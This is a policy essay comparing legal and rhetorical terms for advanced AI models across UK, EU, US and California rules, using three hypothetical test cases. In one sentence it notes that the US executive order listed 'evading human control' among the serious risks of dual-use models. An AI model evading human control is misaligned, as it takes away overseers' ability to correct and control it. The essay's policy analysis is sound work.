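Replacing the word "frontier" in a finished law would change little, but people who write speeches, invitations and first drafts still need a name for these models. In 2023 Oliver Guest wrote a guide for them, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*. He found "frontier AI" very helpful for the most advanced models at a given time, but his default was "advanced AI", which he considered neutral and free of jargon. He had little evidence about how people interpret the terms. For example, his evidence that "frontier" has colonial associations came from one person he spoke to.

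Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions and considers how well they would work in regulation. Maas groups terms by whether they describe an AI system's form, how developers build it, its effect on society or its critical abilities. "Frontier model" appears in two of the groups, because some people define it by training compute and others by what a model can do. Maas also warns that courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning. A judge might therefore read "frontier AI" or "advanced AI" quite differently from the specialists who proposed the term.

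### Three test cases

Suppose a company sells access to a leading chatbot model. It trained the model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model can break into well-defended networks. A rival has published an open model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that can do roughly what the leader could do a year ago, including attacking weakly defended networks. Both models have hundreds of billions of parameters. A drug company has a small program that designs molecules. Anyone who reverses its safety setting can use it to look for poisons, as researchers once did with a real program.

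| Term | Leading chatbot model | Open model | Molecule program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI (UK, September 2023) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Frontier model (California) | Yes | No | No |
| Foundation model | Yes | Yes | No |
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, "with systemic risk" (EU) | Presumed | Presumed | No |
| Advanced AI | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Unclear |
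| Highly capable foundation model | Yes | Probably | No |
| Dual-use foundation model (US, 2023) | Yes | Probably | No |
| High-risk system (EU) | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | Probably not |
| High-risk system (everyday sense) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The terms differ most on the open model. Definitions of "frontier" that rank models tend to leave it out, while most of the others include it. Almost none of the terms cover the molecule program.

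### "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI"

"General-purpose AI" and "foundation model" include the open model because neither term depends on a model's rank. Schuett explains that "frontier AI" refers to a model's abilities relative to those of existing models, while "general-purpose AI" emphasises their range and "foundation model" emphasises the model's role as a base for other products. The two broader terms are less flattering because neither implies that a developer is ahead of its competitors. They also cover many more developers.

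The breadth of alternatives such as "foundation model" makes them vague too. Gupta and colleagues, who preferred "general purpose" for regulation, complained that people could now call any model "foundational" if its training data seemed large to them. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who compared drafts of the EU's AI Act, recommended defining "foundation model" by general-purpose abilities and measuring these with standard tests.

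The EU needed such a term because general models did not fit the Act's original plan to sort AI by use. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, describes the negotiations that followed. The Parliament wanted public disclosures about all foundation models, the Council preferred a code of conduct, and the Commission proposed heavier duties for models with "high impact capabilities". According to the law firm CMS, negotiators still had a proposal about "very capable foundation models" in December 2023, but the final Act does not mention foundation models.

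The Act keeps the broad term and adds a narrower class inside it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties but none of the extra ones, so the provider of the open model in the example would have to meet the full set.

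The EU therefore avoided the word "frontier", but it still needed a name for the most advanced models, and the name it chose met familiar objections. Adams and colleagues report scholars' complaints that misinformation, bias and job losses can come from general-purpose models of any size.

The outer boundary was also hard to draw. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published about two weeks before the duties took effect, sets a rough test of more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to produce language, or to turn text into images or video. A working paper earlier that year had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts. The final test has exceptions. It excludes a model that only transcribes speech or composes music, however much compute went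 into it, and includes an unusually versatile model below the threshold.

The exceptions depend on whether a model shows "significant generality". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the guidelines don't define this term. The Act covers only models that perform many tasks "competently", and Adams and colleagues found no explanation of that word either. They remark that incompetence in people is often a reason for regulation.

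The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, also uses "general-purpose AI", but more loosely than the EU does. It counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt this model of molecular structures to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The EU's test would probably exclude AlphaFold 3.

The review also shows that a broader name does not necessarily keep the subject broad. Both editions were about general-purpose AI. The first, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". The review's chair, Yoshua Bengio, explained that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower review would complement the work of a new United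 Nations panel. Critics of the term "frontier AI" could answer that the word "frontier" came back in the description of the new focus. But the second edition also covers jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions, which few readers would guess from that word.

### "Advanced AI" and "highly capable foundation model"

Guest's default, "advanced AI", has no connection with settlers, and no industry body has taken it as its name. It is still complimentary, though less so than "frontier". It also narrows the subject less, because it doesn't necessarily separate the leading companies from everyone else.

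The term "advanced AI" is vague. Guest admitted that speakers would have to explain what they meant by "advanced", and asked what share of today's systems would count and what share would in a few years. Maas quotes one definition that requires systems to be "substantially more capable (and dangerous)" than existing ones, which excludes every model in the example. Another requires only that systems be highly capable and general-purpose. People also use the phrase loosely. The international review's original title referred to the "Safety of Advanced AI", but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes the review's subject as general-purpose AI.

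"Advanced AI" is a good choice for a speech that doesn't need to specify exactly which systems it means, but a law would have to define it just as carefully as "frontier AI".

"Highly capable foundation model" is clumsier, but it doesn't depend on where the frontier is. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which discussed when developers should let anyone download a model. They avoided "frontier models" because the frontier moves and some dangerous systems "will sit behind the frontier". Their co-authors included Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, who had both worked on the July paper about frontier AI.

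"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" defines a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often at least as well as a human. A model that meets that standard today will still meet it after ten better models have appeared. The term therefore suits decisions about publishing a model, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded it.

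The class keeps growing, though, as it would under any fixed standard, and people can disagree about what "often" and "broad" mean. The term also has links to industry. One of the specialists Guest consulted noted that Microsoft used it in a policy paper in May 2023, before helping to found the Frontier Model Forum. Guest thought officials might understand it more easily than "frontier model", since they already knew "foundation model" from the debate over the AI Act.

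Anderljung and colleagues could have used this phrase alone in July, since their definition of frontier AI began with it, but repeating it on every page would have been awkward.

### "Dual-use foundation model" and "high-risk system"

President Biden's 2023 executive order borrowed the term "dual-use" from controls on technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear power and fertiliser chemicals. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

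A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which matters for open models because users can often remove them. But the order's main reporting threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer of the open model in the example could have had a dual-use model without having to report it. The definition and the threshold covered different models, much as they do for "frontier AI".

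"Dual-use" is the least flattering of these names and describes the danger more precisely than "frontier" does, but it also narrows the subject further. According to Adams and colleagues, groups worried about catastrophic risks welcomed the category, while civil rights and labour groups objected that the class of models the order defined most concretely left out surveillance, discrimination and harm to workers. The handbook recommends the term for laws on weapons and cyberattacks and advises against it for laws mainly about workplaces or consumers. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, though the handbook says the idea survived in American technical guidance.

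The order set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which came closer than most rules to covering narrow tools. But the molecule program in the example learned from chemicals and needed far less compute, so the rule would not have covered it either. Such gaps matter because about 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Seger and colleagues also did not cover narrow tools, although they urged similar care before anyone published a dangerous one.

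"High-risk system" would cover the molecule program if people used the phrase in its everyday sense. One of Guest's specialists liked having a term that sorts systems by how dangerous they are, and said that no other category would match it exactly. But applying the term requires finding out how dangerous each system is, which may be impossible for a new general model before it is trained.

In Europe, "high-risk AI" already has another meaning. The AI Act's high-risk systems include AI that acts as a safety component in certain products and AI intended for sensitive uses such as hiring. The category covers many of the present-day harms that concern critics of the term "frontier". It is much less suited to covering a criminal's misuse of a drug-design program, because it is based on the purpose for which a company supplies a system.

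It also fits general models badly. Adams and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students, a high-risk use of a general model. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school then takes on a provider's legal duties, including managing the system's risks and documenting it. The developer knows far more about the model but may not know that the school is using it this way.

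### Faults that a new name would keep

The most serious fault of the word "frontier" is that it suggests a ranking. Guest noticed that the July definition conflicts with this ordinary meaning, since a future model could be dangerous and still be well behind the leaders. Maas thinks a law that defined the term by comparison with other models could fail to cover harmful models that had fallen behind. A minister worried about open models has good reason to prefer "highly capable" or simply "dangerous".

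The word "frontier" itself also carries an association with settlers, though the effect of this on readers is unproven. Its connection with industry is partly an accident, because companies created that link by naming the Frontier Model Forum after it. They could have done the same with "highly capable foundation model", which Microsoft was already using.

Other faults come from the compute threshold in the definition, and would remain if another name were defined the same way. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", a term that does not suggest adventure. According to Maas, the threshold began at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept getting faster. California now requires its technology department to review the definition of "frontier model" every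 year, and the same review would be needed if the law said "advanced model". Adams and colleagues also warn that the definition may miss small models that developers distil from larger ones, and groups of small models that become more capable by working together.

"Foundation model", "general-purpose AI" and "dual-use foundation model" would also leave out the molecule program. All three terms cover only models that are useful for many tasks, so a narrow tool would need its own rule whichever term was used.

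A rule against a specific harm may not need a term for AI. Adams and colleagues end their handbook by recommending that legislators consider regulating the harm directly. A law against making nerve agents applies whether the maker found the formula with a chatbot, a drug-design program or a library book. But that law applies to the person who makes the poison, so a government that also wants developers to test their models before release has to specify which models.
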